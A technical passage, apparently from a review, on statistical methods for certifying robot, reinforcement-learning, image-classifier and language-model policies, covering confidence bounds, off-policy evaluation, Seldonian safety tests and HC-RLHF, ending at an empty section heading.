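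Developers often want to know which of two policies is better and don't need a bound for either. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) adapted the betting method to the difference between two policies' scores, with a rule for stopping early. On existing data from more than 4,500 hardware runs and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer runs than standard tests of fixed size. Scores for partial progress helped, because they distinguish a robot that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves.

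### Replacing some real runs with simulations

Badithela and colleagues combine a few real tests with many simulated ones. They estimate the real mean score as

(average simulated score over all objects) + (average of real minus simulated score over the objects tested both ways).

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. They then compute an exact interval with the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

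In one experiment, a robot had to pick up objects and put them on a plate. The real tests covered 60 objects with five runs each, and the simulator added 700 more objects. Using both, the 90% confidence interval had an average width of 0.16, compared with 0.187 for the real tests alone. Without simulation, an equally narrow interval would have required real tests on about a third more objects.

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 in this experiment. For a second policy with a correlation of 0.59, the method saved just over 20% of the real tests. When Badithela and colleagues tested that policy from a different set of starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved no real tests. Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than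 the real scores do.

The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiments, Badithela and colleagues took the simulated objects from a public collection of 3D models, which they filtered to resemble their 120 real objects. The interval is therefore exact only to the extent that the two collections are alike, and the formula provides no way to check this.

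### Reinforcement-learning policies under noise

A buyer may receive a policy only as a sealed program or an online service, with no access to its training or internal workings. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for this situation. The test uses the Clopper–Pearson bound because the Wald interval's coverage is erratic and often too low for failure rates near 0 or 1.

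An episode counts as a failure if the policy does not complete its task or exceeds a safety budget. Counting both prevents a policy from passing by ending every episode before anything dangerous can happen.

GS and colleagues trained four policies for each of three simulated robots: a walking "ant", a car and a simple point robot. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a penalty for unsafe behavior. Each type of noise had nine settings, combining three levels of noise in the policy's observations with three in its actions. Each policy completed 10,000 episodes in each setting. To make all nine bounds hold together with 90% confidence, GS and colleagues divided the 10% error level by nine, leaving 1.1% for each bound. A policy passed if its upper bound was at most 5%.

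Without noise, 2 of the 12 policies passed. These are some of the results:

| Robot and policy | Task failures | Safety violations | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | fail |
| Ant, TRPO with safety penalty | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | pass |
| Car, PPO | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | fail |
| Car, TRPO with safety penalty | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | fail |
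| Point robot, TRPO with safety penalty | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | pass |

The car policy with a failure rate of 4.6% failed to meet the limit only because the error level was split among its bound and eight others. If the plan had included only the noiseless setting, the bound would have been 4.9% and the policy would have passed. Either plan is valid as long as the certifier chooses it before seeing the results.

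Noise in the actions hardly affected the point robot's safest policy, which still failed in about 3% of episodes at the highest noise level. But even the lowest level of normally distributed noise in its observations raised the failure rate to 39%. That result is much more useful than the noiseless test to a buyer with imprecise sensors. Each of the nine bounds applies only to the noise setting it was computed for, not to the settings in between.

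With 10,000 episodes, the choice between the Wald and Clopper–Pearson bounds makes little difference unless failures are very rare. For the point robot in the table, the Wald bound would be 3.25%, compared with 3.28% for Clopper–Pearson. The definition of failure matters far more. Under small, bounded disturbances, the average upper bound for this policy was 3.3% with a safety budget of 100 and 47.5% with a budget of 25.

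GS and colleagues also report lower bounds on the mean reward, computed with Hoeffding's inequality. The point robot's mean reward was 21.7, and the lower bound was −278. The gap of 300 implies that they assumed a reward range about 20,000 wide, so even 10,000 episodes gave a bound with no practical value. If the rewards varied very little, Gaffke's lower bound would be at most about 9 points below the mean for the same range and error level.

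Far fewer episodes would be enough to certify a good policy. GS and colleagues calculate that certifying a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, 105 with 2 failures or 306 with 10. Splitting the error level across nine settings raises the 45 to 88 per setting. They suggest adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. Giving up early can't raise the error rate, because it can only prevent an approval, but approving the policy as soon as the bound passes would raise it.

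### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier's answer for one input in the same way, with a noisy copy of the input as each run. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, which returns the most likely class under the noise. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies the method to software that recognizes altered copies of known images, sets out the standard procedure:

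1. Classify a small set of noisy copies and select the most frequent class.
2. Classify a new set of n noisy copies and count how many receive that class.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound p on the probability of that class.
4. Issue a certificate if p is high enough, which normally means above ½.

The two sets must be separate because the most frequent class in a sample tends to appear there more often than expected from its true probability. Using the same copies to select the class and count its successes would bias the count upward.

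For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, *RRISE* (2026) gives the certified radius as

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. No change to the input with a Euclidean length below R can change the smoothed classifier's answer, provided that the lower bound p is correct. The software generates the noise itself, so the runs really are independent and identically distributed, which is hard to ensure with a robot.

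The number of copies determines both the computing cost and the largest possible radius. *RRISE* reports that certifying 50,000 images from the ImageNet collection with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). The table scales this cost in proportion to the number of copies and shows the certified radius at an error level of 0.1% per image:

| Noisy copies per image | Radius if all copies agree | Radius if 99% agree | GPU-hours for 50,000 images |
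|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ | 15 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ | 150 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ | 1,500 |

If 99% of the copies agree, no number of copies can raise the radius above 2.33σ. Increasing the copies from 10,000 to 100,000 takes ten times the computation and raises the radius by less than 4%. If all the copies agree, the radius keeps growing as copies are added, but ever more slowly. In that case the number of copies limits the certificate, and a better classifier would not help.

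More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the image harder to recognize. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that a classifier trained only on clean images often gives inconsistent answers for noisy ones, which sharply reduces the share of images it can certify. Developers therefore usually train with noise as well, which somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images.

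The error level applies to each image separately, so at 0.1%, an average of up to 50 in 50,000 certificates may be wrong. The certificates also cover only small additive changes, so they do not rule out attacks that alter an image in other ways. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

Several studies from 2026 try to reduce the computation that certification requires. *RRISE* attributes this computation to the standard method's practice of estimating the probability from scratch for every image, and proposes a surrogate that estimates the radius instead. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes certificates that need less computation and have marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs. Such a guarantee can be enough for reporting a classifier's overall robustness, but it is weaker for a user who relies on the certificate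 for one particular image.

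## Certifying a new policy from records of an older one

Test runs of an unproven policy can be too dangerous or too expensive. A hospital cannot ethically try an untested treatment rule on hundreds of patients just to measure its failure rate, but it may have years of records from the rule it already uses. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

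Thomas wanted a lower bound as well as an estimate because off-policy estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. He also saw that companies often did not deploy policies trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, because its algorithms had a reputation for working only after expert tuning. A bound computed before deployment could give a company a reason to try such a policy.

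### Reweighting old runs

Suppose the old policy chooses action A in 10% of runs and action B in the rest. A always succeeds and B succeeds half the time, so the old policy's success rate is 55%. The new policy would choose A in 20% of runs, which gives it a success rate of 60%.

To estimate this from old runs, the analyst gives each run an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Runs with A get a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2, and runs with B get 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The expected value of weight times score is then

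0.1 × 2 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.6,

which is the new policy's success rate.

If a run has L steps, its weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = [ π_new(a₁|o₁) / π_old(a₁|o₁) ] · … · [ π_new(a_L|o_L) / π_old(a_L|o_L) ],

where π(a|o) is the probability that a policy takes action a after observation o. The probability of a run also depends on how the environment responds, but those factors are the same for both policies and cancel. The analyst therefore needs no model of the environment, only the recorded observations and actions and the probabilities with which each policy chooses them. If g is the run's score, between 0 and 1, the weighted score X = w · g has the new policy's mean score μ as its expected value.

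This requires that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. Thomas proved that even without this condition, the expected weighted score is never above μ, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on μ.

Missing information is a more serious problem. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, explains that the standard methods assume the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, the treatment looks worse in the records than it is, and no confidence bound corrects for this. The problem does not arise if the old policy was a computer program whose inputs were logged.

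### A range of one million

Now suppose each run has 20 such choices between A and B. The largest ratio at each step is 2, so the largest possible weight is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A run gets this weight only if the old policy chooses A 20 times in a row, which happens with probability 10⁻²⁰. The average weight is exactly 1, but about two thirds of the weights are below 0.5, and only about 1 in 400 is above 13.

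To compare the bounds on a case with a known answer, suppose that every run succeeds whatever the actions. The true mean is then 1, and each weighted score equals its weight. In a sample of 10,000 runs where each weight occurs about as often as expected, the sample mean is 0.99 and the largest weight is 62.

Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range divided by √n, and the range is about a million. Its 95% lower bound is −12,800, which is useless because scores are never negative. The range term in the empirical Bernstein bound is proportional to the range divided by n, which gives a lower bound of −900. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 165 trillion runs with Hoeffding's inequality and about 90 million with empirical Bernstein.

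Anderson's lower bound moves probability from the highest observed scores to 0, so it depends on the largest observed weight, 62, not the largest possible one. Here the bound is 0.80. But Thomas notes that Anderson's method requires identically distributed scores, so all the runs must come from a single old policy.

### Capping the largest weighted scores

Thomas's own bound, the collapsed-upper-tail or CUT inequality, makes empirical Bernstein usable by shrinking the range. The analyst chooses a cap c and replaces every weighted score X above c with c. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the capped scores is also a lower bound on μ. For m runs with capped scores Y, sample mean Ȳ and sample standard deviation σ̂, the bound is

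L = Ȳ − σ̂ · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / m ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

This is the empirical Bernstein bound with the cap c in place of the range. With 8,000 runs of the example, a cap of 1 gives a bound of 0.52 because it removes much of the mean, and a cap of 1,000 gives −0.15 because the last term is too large. The best cap is about 28, which gives 0.89.

The proof treats the cap c as a fixed number, so the analyst must choose it without looking at the scores used in the bound. Thomas therefore set aside a random fifth of the runs, used them to predict which cap would give the highest bound, and computed the bound from the rest. Léon Bottou and colleagues had published a similar method in 2013, but they used the fifth-largest weight in the sample as the threshold and set larger weights to zero, whereas Thomas kept part of their value. Bottou's method is only approximate because the threshold comes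 from the same data as the bound.

The CUT inequality allows several old policies, with a different cap for each run if necessary.

### Thomas's experiments

In 2015, Thomas compared these methods on three problems, using between 10 and 10,000 old runs and 100 trials for each sample size. In most of the tests, he reduced the variance by weighting each reward only by the choices made up to that point, since later choices cannot affect it. In his gridworld experiments, the estimate's mean squared error was typically 1.5 to 15 times smaller than with ordinary weights.

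Thomas tested the bounds in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares to reach a goal. He used five policies of different quality and bounded the performance of one from runs of another. The true scores were about 0.9 or higher, but Hoeffding's inequality and empirical Bernstein never gave a lower bound above zero, and some bounds were around −10⁵⁸. CUT gave the highest exact bound in almost every case, though Anderson's method was sometimes better with few runs, when both bounds were loose. CUT also beat the method of Bottou and colleagues when both used ordinary weights, even though theirs has no guarantee.

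In the mountain car problem, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first reverse up the slope behind it. The old policy needed 28 steps on average to reach the top, and the new one needed 7. The methods ranked in much the same order as before, and the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds were again extremely low. Thomas had already shortened the runs by holding each action for 20 time steps, partly because the huge ranges could otherwise cause numerical overflow.

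The third problem was closer to a real decision. Thomas used a model trained on real data to simulate visitors to a large company's website. The policy chose between two groups of advertisements on up to 10 visits per person. The old policy's click rate was 0.432%. CUT gave a 95% lower bound of 0.447% for the new policy, using 100,000 simulated visitor histories, of which 90% came from the old policy and 10% from choosing at random. The company could therefore have concluded that the new policy was better before using it on any visitors. The new policy's true click rate was about 0.496%.

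The exact methods had error rates near zero in all three problems, where 5% was permitted. Student's t and BCa, the bias-corrected bootstrap, had error rates of roughly 5%, although 100 trials are too few to distinguish 5% from 3% or 8%. BCa combined with a weighted estimator gave the tightest bounds, and Thomas recommended it for users who could accept an approximate guarantee. In some gridworld tests, however, this combination had an error rate far above 5%.

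### Why the weighted estimators failed

A weighted estimator divides by the total weight instead of the number of runs:

(w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

This removes much of the variance. In the example where every run succeeds, the estimate is exactly 1 for any sample. But the estimator is biased toward the old policy's performance. With a single run, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's score, so its expected value is the old policy's mean.

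Suppose the old policy takes some action in only 1 of 10,000 runs, and that action always fails while every other action succeeds. The new policy would take it in half of its runs, so its true success rate is 50%. A sample of 1,000 old runs has a 90% chance of not including the action at all. Every run in the sample is then a success with a weight of about 0.5. The ordinary average of the weighted outcomes is about 0.5, which is correct, but the weighted estimator divides by the total weight and gives 100%. The bootstrap cannot reveal the error, because every resample also gives 100%.

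The high error rates in the gridworld had the same cause, and occurred with small samples when the new policy was worse than the old one. In one comparison, the old policy scored about 0.97, and with few runs the average of the 95% lower bounds was above the new policy's true performance. Thomas showed that these bounds rarely exceeded the better policy's performance, and argued that they would therefore seldom lead anyone to wrongly conclude that the new policy was an improvement.

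This defense works only if the new policy has to beat the old one. A company might instead want to replace an expensive policy that scores 0.97 with a cheaper one that scores at least 0.90. If the cheaper policy scores 0.85, a bound close to the old policy's performance could lead the company to adopt it by mistake.

### One-step decisions

The range is much smaller when each run has only one decision, as in many recommendation systems. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, compared three 95% lower bounds on simulated data with 10 possible actions and 400 to 12,800 records. They wanted to tune a learning algorithm's settings without favoring policies that looked good by luck.

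The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds always held but were very loose. When the old policy chose almost the same action every time, the importance ratios could be so large that both bounds were too low to appear on the chart. Student's t gave the tightest bound in every setting, with an error rate of around 5%.

Saito and Nomura used a version of Hoeffding's inequality whose margin is about 2.2 times as wide as a one-sided bound requires, so their comparison overstates the inequality's disadvantage. They also did not test Anderson's method or CUT, which depend much less on the range. Student's t is a reasonable choice for tuning, where ranking the candidates well matters more than having a guarantee. Its lower bound is also conservative when the importance weights produce a long upper tail, as they usually do.

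### Gaffke's bound on weighted scores

Gaffke's lower bound can be used without knowing the largest possible weight or applying a cap. The theorem by Vlassis and Thomas applies to weighted scores from independent runs because these scores are independent, never negative and all have mean μ.

The runs can also come from several old policies. The weights vary much more for runs from a policy very different from the new one than for runs from a similar policy, but the theorem does not require identical distributions. Bissias and Learned-Miller caution that the bound covers the largest of the means. This is not a problem here, because every mean equals μ, or is lower if an old policy never took some of the new policy's actions.

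The next table compares the methods on the example with 20 choices per run, where the true mean is 1. Each weight again occurs about as often as expected.

| 95% lower bound | Guaranteed | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | yes | −128,000 | −12,800 |
| Empirical Bernstein | yes | −91,000 | −900 |
| CUT, with the best cap | yes | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Anderson | yes | 0.43 | 0.80 |
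| Student's t | no | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Gaffke | yes | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gaffke's bound is even slightly higher than Student's t on these samples. The t bound subtracts the same margin whether the long tail is above or below the mean, while Gaffke's method reweights the observed scores, which accounts for the tail's direction. With 10,000 runs, CUT's bound is 0.10 below the sample mean and Gaffke's is less than 0.04 below it. There is little reason to keep using CUT for weighted scores of this kind.

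The theorem does not cover records from a system that was still learning, because each run then influences the policy used in later runs. Betting can handle such records because each run's weighted score still has mean μ given everything that happened before it, provided that the analyst knows the action probabilities used in that run. Zhu and Duchi point out that the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas needs a condition only on each score's mean given the earlier scores. The method's lower bound also doesn't require an upper limit on the scores, as long as the gambler bets only that scores will be high.

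### How many old runs a certificate takes

A safety certificate usually needs an upper bound on a failure rate. Thomas recommends reversing the scores before weighting them, so that the analyst weights the successes, bounds the new policy's success rate from below, and subtracts that bound from 1. Weighting the failures directly does not work well, because an upper bound would again need the largest possible weight.

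Certifying a new policy from old records takes far more data than testing it directly, even when no run fails. In the example with 20 choices, where the weights have a standard deviation of 2.7, certifying a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes roughly 200,000 old runs with Gaffke's bound, compared with 299 runs of the new policy. Old records are therefore better suited to showing that a new policy beats a mediocre one than to certifying that failures are very rare.

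The number of records needed for a given precision also grows exponentially with the length of a run. The average squared weight is 1.11 for one choice, 8.2 for 20 choices and about 38,000 for 100 choices, so runs with 100 choices would require about 5,000 times as many records as runs with 20.

No bound can make up for records with almost no runs like the new policy's. Suppose the old policy flips a fair coin between A and B at each of 20 steps and the new policy always chooses A. Only about one old run in a million matches the new policy, and all the others have a weight of 0. In 99% of samples of 10,000 runs, every weighted score is 0, and so is Gaffke's lower bound. If a sample contains one matching run that succeeds, the estimated success rate is about 105 and the lower bound is 5.4. Both exceed 1, the highest possible success rate. This error is consistent with the guarantee because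 it occurs in only about 1% of samples.

Taufiq proposes weighting each run by the ratio of its outcome's probability under the new policy to that under the old one, regardless of the actions that led to it. This can reduce the variance. In the example where every run succeeds, the outcomes are equally likely under both policies, so every weight would be 1 and the variance would be zero. However, the analyst usually has to estimate these ratios from data, whereas the ratios of action probabilities are known if both policies are programs. An exact bound computed with estimated ratios is no longer guaranteed to hold for the new policy's true mean.

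## Learning algorithms that return a policy only if it passes a bound

A learning algorithm often searches for a policy using the same data that a certifier would want for testing it. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) proposed building certification into the algorithm. The user defines unacceptable behavior and chooses an error level, and the algorithm returns a policy only if a confidence bound at that level indicates that the policy avoids the behavior. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

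Write D for the data, a(D) for the policy that the algorithm returns, and g for a measure of harm that is above zero when the policy is unacceptable. If the limit on the failure rate is 5%, g is the true failure rate minus 5%. The algorithm is Seldonian if

P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability applies to runs of the algorithm, not to a particular policy. If many users each ran the algorithm on fresh data, it would return an unacceptable policy to at most a fraction δ of them.

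### Search, test, return or refuse

Most Seldonian algorithms follow the same steps:

1. Split the data at random into a search part and a test part.
2. Use the search part to find one candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Compute an upper bound on the candidate's g from the test part. This is the safety test.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

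If the data come from an older policy, the bound uses importance-weighted scores instead of new runs.

In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data in the search part and 80% in the test part. The search predicts the result of the safety test from the candidate's mean and standard deviation on the search part, plus the margin for a test of the planned size. This prediction is usually too optimistic because the search chose the candidate for doing well on the same data, so the general version of the algorithm doubles the margin. For a candidate that fails in 2% of the search runs, doubling the margin raises the predicted 95% bound for a test with 800 runs from 2.8% to 3.6%.

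The search penalizes a candidate predicted to fail the safety test by enough to rank it below every candidate predicted to pass. The penalty grows with the predicted bound, which steers the search toward safer candidates. Bad predictions only lead to more refusals and cannot break the guarantee, because the algorithm returns a candidate only if it passes the safety test.

These algorithms are suitable only when returning no solution is acceptable, as it usually is when a hospital or company can keep its current policy. Some decisions cannot wait, and Thomas and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit such cases. An algorithm can also return no solution because the request was impossible, for example if a user asks for two kinds of fairness that no predictor can satisfy together.

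### Why the safety test needs its own data

Suppose a developer trains 100 candidate policies, each with a true failure rate of 6%, so none meets a limit of 5%. The developer tests every candidate on the same 100 tasks, and their failures are independent. With a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, a candidate passes if it fails at most once. Each candidate has a 1.5% chance of passing, well below the 5% chance of error that the bound allows. But the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 78%, so a developer who picks the candidate with the fewest failures and computes its bound from those same runs will approve an unsafe policy that often.

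The bound is exact, but it is guaranteed to hold only for a policy chosen without looking at the runs. If the developer runs the chosen candidate on 100 new tasks, luck in the earlier runs doesn't affect the result, and the risk of a wrong approval is 1.5% again.

Searching only among policies whose bounds meet the limit does not give the same guarantee, though it is easy to assume that it does. Thomas and colleagues point out that such a search can return an unsafe policy with a probability as high as δ times the number of candidates. If δ is 5%, that product reaches 100% with 20 candidates and no longer guarantees anything, and training a neural network compares far more than 20.

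Splitting the data is unnecessary if the user has only a few candidates and names them in advance. For their diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues tested every candidate on all the data and divided the error level by the number of candidates. With thousands of candidates, this would make each bound much looser, whereas the bound from a safety test on separate data does not loosen as the search considers more candidates.

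### Refusals and wrong approvals

The choice of bound determines how often the algorithm refuses a good policy and how often it returns a bad one. Suppose the safety test has 200 runs, the limit on the failure rate is 5% and the error level is 5%. The binomial distribution gives these results:

| Bound in the safety test | Most failures that pass | Chance of approving a policy that fails in 2% of runs | Chance of approving a policy that fails in just over 5% |
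|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, square-root form | never passes | 0% | 0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 | 1.8% | under 0.01% |
| Hoeffding, relative-entropy form | 3 | 43% | 0.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson or Gaffke | 4 | 63% | 2.6% |
| Student's t | 6 | 89% | 12.4% |

With the square-root form of Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm rejects every candidate, even one that never fails, because the margin alone is 8.7 percentage points. With Student's t, it approves most good candidates, but it also approves a barely unacceptable one more than twice as often as the error level allows.

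The first published algorithms had to choose between exact and approximate bounds. Thomas and colleagues called an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its safety test uses an approximate bound. They compared both kinds of algorithm on a simulated hiring problem, in which a linear formula predicts applicants' aptitude from a résumé score. Ordinary regression overrated one group of applicants and underrated the other, with an average gap of 0.67. The Seldonian version had to keep the gap below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

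With Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm needed about 500,000 applicants before it returned a formula more often than not. With Student's t, it needed about 1,500. In 2,000 trials at each data size, the Hoeffding version never returned a formula that broke the limit, and the t version did so less than 5% of the time.

The simulation strongly favors Student's t because it draws aptitudes and résumé scores from normal distributions. The errors of any linear formula are therefore exactly normal within each group, as the t-test assumes. Hoeffding's inequality requires a known range, but normal errors are unbounded, so only the "approximate" method's assumption holds here. The comparison shows how much more data Hoeffding's inequality requires than Student's t, but not how reliable Student's t would be if errors were rare and severe.

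The experiments on more realistic problems also used the t-test. On records of 43,303 Brazilian students, ordinary regression predicted grades with a gap of 0.28 grade points in favor of men. The t version reduced the gap to 0.03, within the limit of 0.05, but its predictions were slightly less accurate. In 200 simulated trials of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, the t version never returned a treatment rule that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard learning algorithm often did, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

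### Several objectives at once

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, wanted policies at least as good as the old one on each of several objectives. One of their algorithms runs a safety test on old records and divides the error level among the objectives. They tested it on 100 random gridworlds in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding pits, using 10 to 2,000 recorded episodes and an error level of 10%. The rate at which it returned a policy worse than the old one on at least one objective, averaged over different user priorities and old policies, was below 10% at every data size.

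They had first tried the CUT inequality, Thomas's extension of empirical Bernstein, but found its results very conservative and used Student's t in all their experiments. They acknowledge that the failure rate could then in theory exceed δ, but consider this unlikely in practice.

The conservatism may have come partly from the cap. Satija and colleagues capped scores at 0.5, so the lower bound could never be above 0.5. If the old policy scored more than that on the same scale, no new policy could pass. A better cap can give a much tighter bound, as in the earlier example with 20 choices per run, so their experience is weak evidence against exact bounds in general.

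Their guarantee has other gaps besides the assumption of normality. The algorithm mixes a newly trained policy with the old one in ten different proportions, tests all ten mixtures on the same held-out records and returns the best one that passes. The error level accounts for the number of objectives but not for testing ten mixtures. The mixtures are similar, so their results tend to rise and fall together, which probably keeps the extra error small. The test also treats the old policy's average in the records as its true performance, although that average is an estimate.

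They then applied their methods to records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, where they treated the error level δ as a setting to tune. If a developer adjusts δ to get better results, it is no longer a valid bound on how often the algorithm may be wrong.

### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, uses people's comparisons of answers to learn a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harmfulness. It looks for a language model with a high average reward and an average cost of at most zero.

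While searching for a policy, HC-RLHF adds a deliberately large margin to the average cost, equal to four times the Student's t margin for the current batch of answers plus twice the margin for the safety test. The safety test then computes a Student's t upper bound on the average cost from 4,000 held-out prompts, at an error level of 10%. An appendix shows how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead if the cost has a known range.

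Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To measure the failure rate, they repeated the whole procedure 30 times with the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, and a data size of 1,000. None of the 30 models was unsafe. Each trial resampled the same original data, so the trials were not independent. If they had been, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate would have been 9.5%, just within the permitted 10%.

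All 30 candidates were also safe before the test, and all of them passed it. This result supports the cautious search, but the experiment doesn't measure how often the test would let an unsafe candidate through, because there were none. Measuring that would require testing candidates slightly above the limit.

A second experiment used 72,000 prompts for training and tried five limits on the average cost, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a similar constraint but no safety test, missed the two strictest. Each limit had only one trial. HC-RLHF did not seem to make the answers less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini judged the answers of the HC-RLHF version of Llama 3.2 3B more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

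The proof of the guarantee assumes that costs are normally distributed. With 4,000 prompts, departures from normality are probably a minor problem. If the costs have a skewness of 2, the same approximation as before puts the actual error rate at about 10.4% instead of 10%. Only very rare and extreme costs would make the error rate much higher.

A bigger problem is that the limit has no fixed meaning, because the cost model's training depends only on the difference between the costs of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the human comparisons equally well, but it could make a passing policy fail. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. Also, because the limit applies to the average cost, many very harmless answers can offset a few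 terrible ones. No confidence bound, exact or approximate, can fix either problem. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts keep the same distribution after deployment, as the paper acknowledges.

### Is a t-test good enough for a guarantee?

The argument against the t-test is that an algorithm using it cannot guarantee the error rate it claims to. A user who sets δ to 5% expects at most 5% wrong approvals, but in the example with 200 runs the actual rate can be 12.4%. The user has no way to notice this, because a main attraction of the Seldonian design is that users don't need to understand the statistics. Thomas and colleagues recognized this danger and asked researchers to state clearly what a quasi-Seldonian algorithm assumes. Later papers have not always kept the "quasi-Seldonian" label. Chittepu and colleagues state in their abstract that they prove their method will not return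 an unsafe solution more often than the user allows, but they mention the normality assumption only in the body of the paper.

The case for the t-test is that a test doesn't protect users if it never approves a policy. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the formal definition, but its users either keep their old policy, which may be harmful, or give up on safety tests and deploy whatever ordinary training produces. Thomas and colleagues argue that having too little data does not justify going back to methods without any guarantee, and that an approximate guarantee is a sensible middle ground.

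This argument was strong when the alternative was Hoeffding's inequality with 500,000 applicants, but it is much weaker against an exact test that approves a good policy 63% of the time. A developer who finds 63% too low can collect more data. With 311 held-out runs instead of 200, the Clopper–Pearson test approves the good policy 90% of the time and keeps wrong approvals below 5%. A developer who can't get more data can raise the error level instead. At δ = 12.4%, the Clopper–Pearson test with 200 runs allows 6 failures, the same number as Student's t at a nominal 5%. The two tests then make the same decisions, but the Clopper–Pearson certificate states the correct error level.

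*Conformal* methods offer a weaker guarantee, typically controlling the average rate of violations instead of ensuring with high probability that the returned policy meets its limit. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), guarantees on the average are tighter but allow occasional violations, while high-probability guarantees are more conservative and protect against the worst outcomes. The paper also notes that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that someone else has already trained; its safety test can reject such a policy but cannot make it safer.

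### Replacing Student's t with Gaffke's bound

All the algorithms above predate the July 2026 proof that Gaffke's interval is exact. Thomas is an author of that proof and of all three papers that use the t-test, so the choice of that test reflects one research group's view of the methods then available more than three independent judgments.

Switching to Gaffke's bound would change only the safety test. The search can keep its t margins, which are quick to compute and easy to optimize, because the guarantee does not depend on them. Computing the final bound takes one function call in Abraham's Python or R package.

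In the hiring example, Gaffke's bound would need somewhat more data than Student's t. With 1,500 applicants, the test part has 1,200, or 600 pairs with one applicant from each group. If the difference between the two errors in a pair can be at most 10, the added worst-case score raises the bound by about 10/600, or 0.017, which is about a sixth of the permitted gap of 0.1. A moderately larger sample, still far smaller than 500,000 applicants, would make up for this.

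For a language model, suppose the costs lie between −20 and 20, with a standard deviation of 5 and no strong skew. With 4,000 prompts and an error level of 10%, the bounds add these margins to the average cost:

| Bound | Guaranteed | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | no | 0.10 |
| Gaffke | yes | 0.11 |
| Hoeffding | yes | 0.68 |

The guarantee has almost no downside here, in line with the large-sample result of Ming and colleagues. But it requires a known maximum cost, and a learned cost model has no natural maximum. Cutting off high costs would hide the worst answers. It is better to have reviewers mark each held-out answer as harmful or harmless and to set a limit on the harmful share. Each score is then 0 or 1, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies, and the limit no longer depends on the cost model's zero point.

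Using old records can also cause difficulties, because Gaffke's lower bound requires scores that are never negative. In their main gridworld tests, Satija and colleagues used a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts from a model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for the model's errors. With large weights, the correction can be very negative, so the estimate has no useful lower limit. A developer who wants the exact guarantee would have to use ordinary weighting instead, which usually gives more variable estimates, and might lose some of the data efficiency that made the t-test attractive.

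## Repeated testing, dependent runs and changed conditions

A safety test that uses Gaffke's bound does not need to assume normality, but it still needs several other assumptions that approximate bounds also require. The number of runs must not depend on the results, the runs must be independent, deployment must resemble the test, and the scores and their range must be correct. If any of these assumptions is false, an exact bound can be wrong far more often than its error level allows.

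### Stopping as soon as the bound passes

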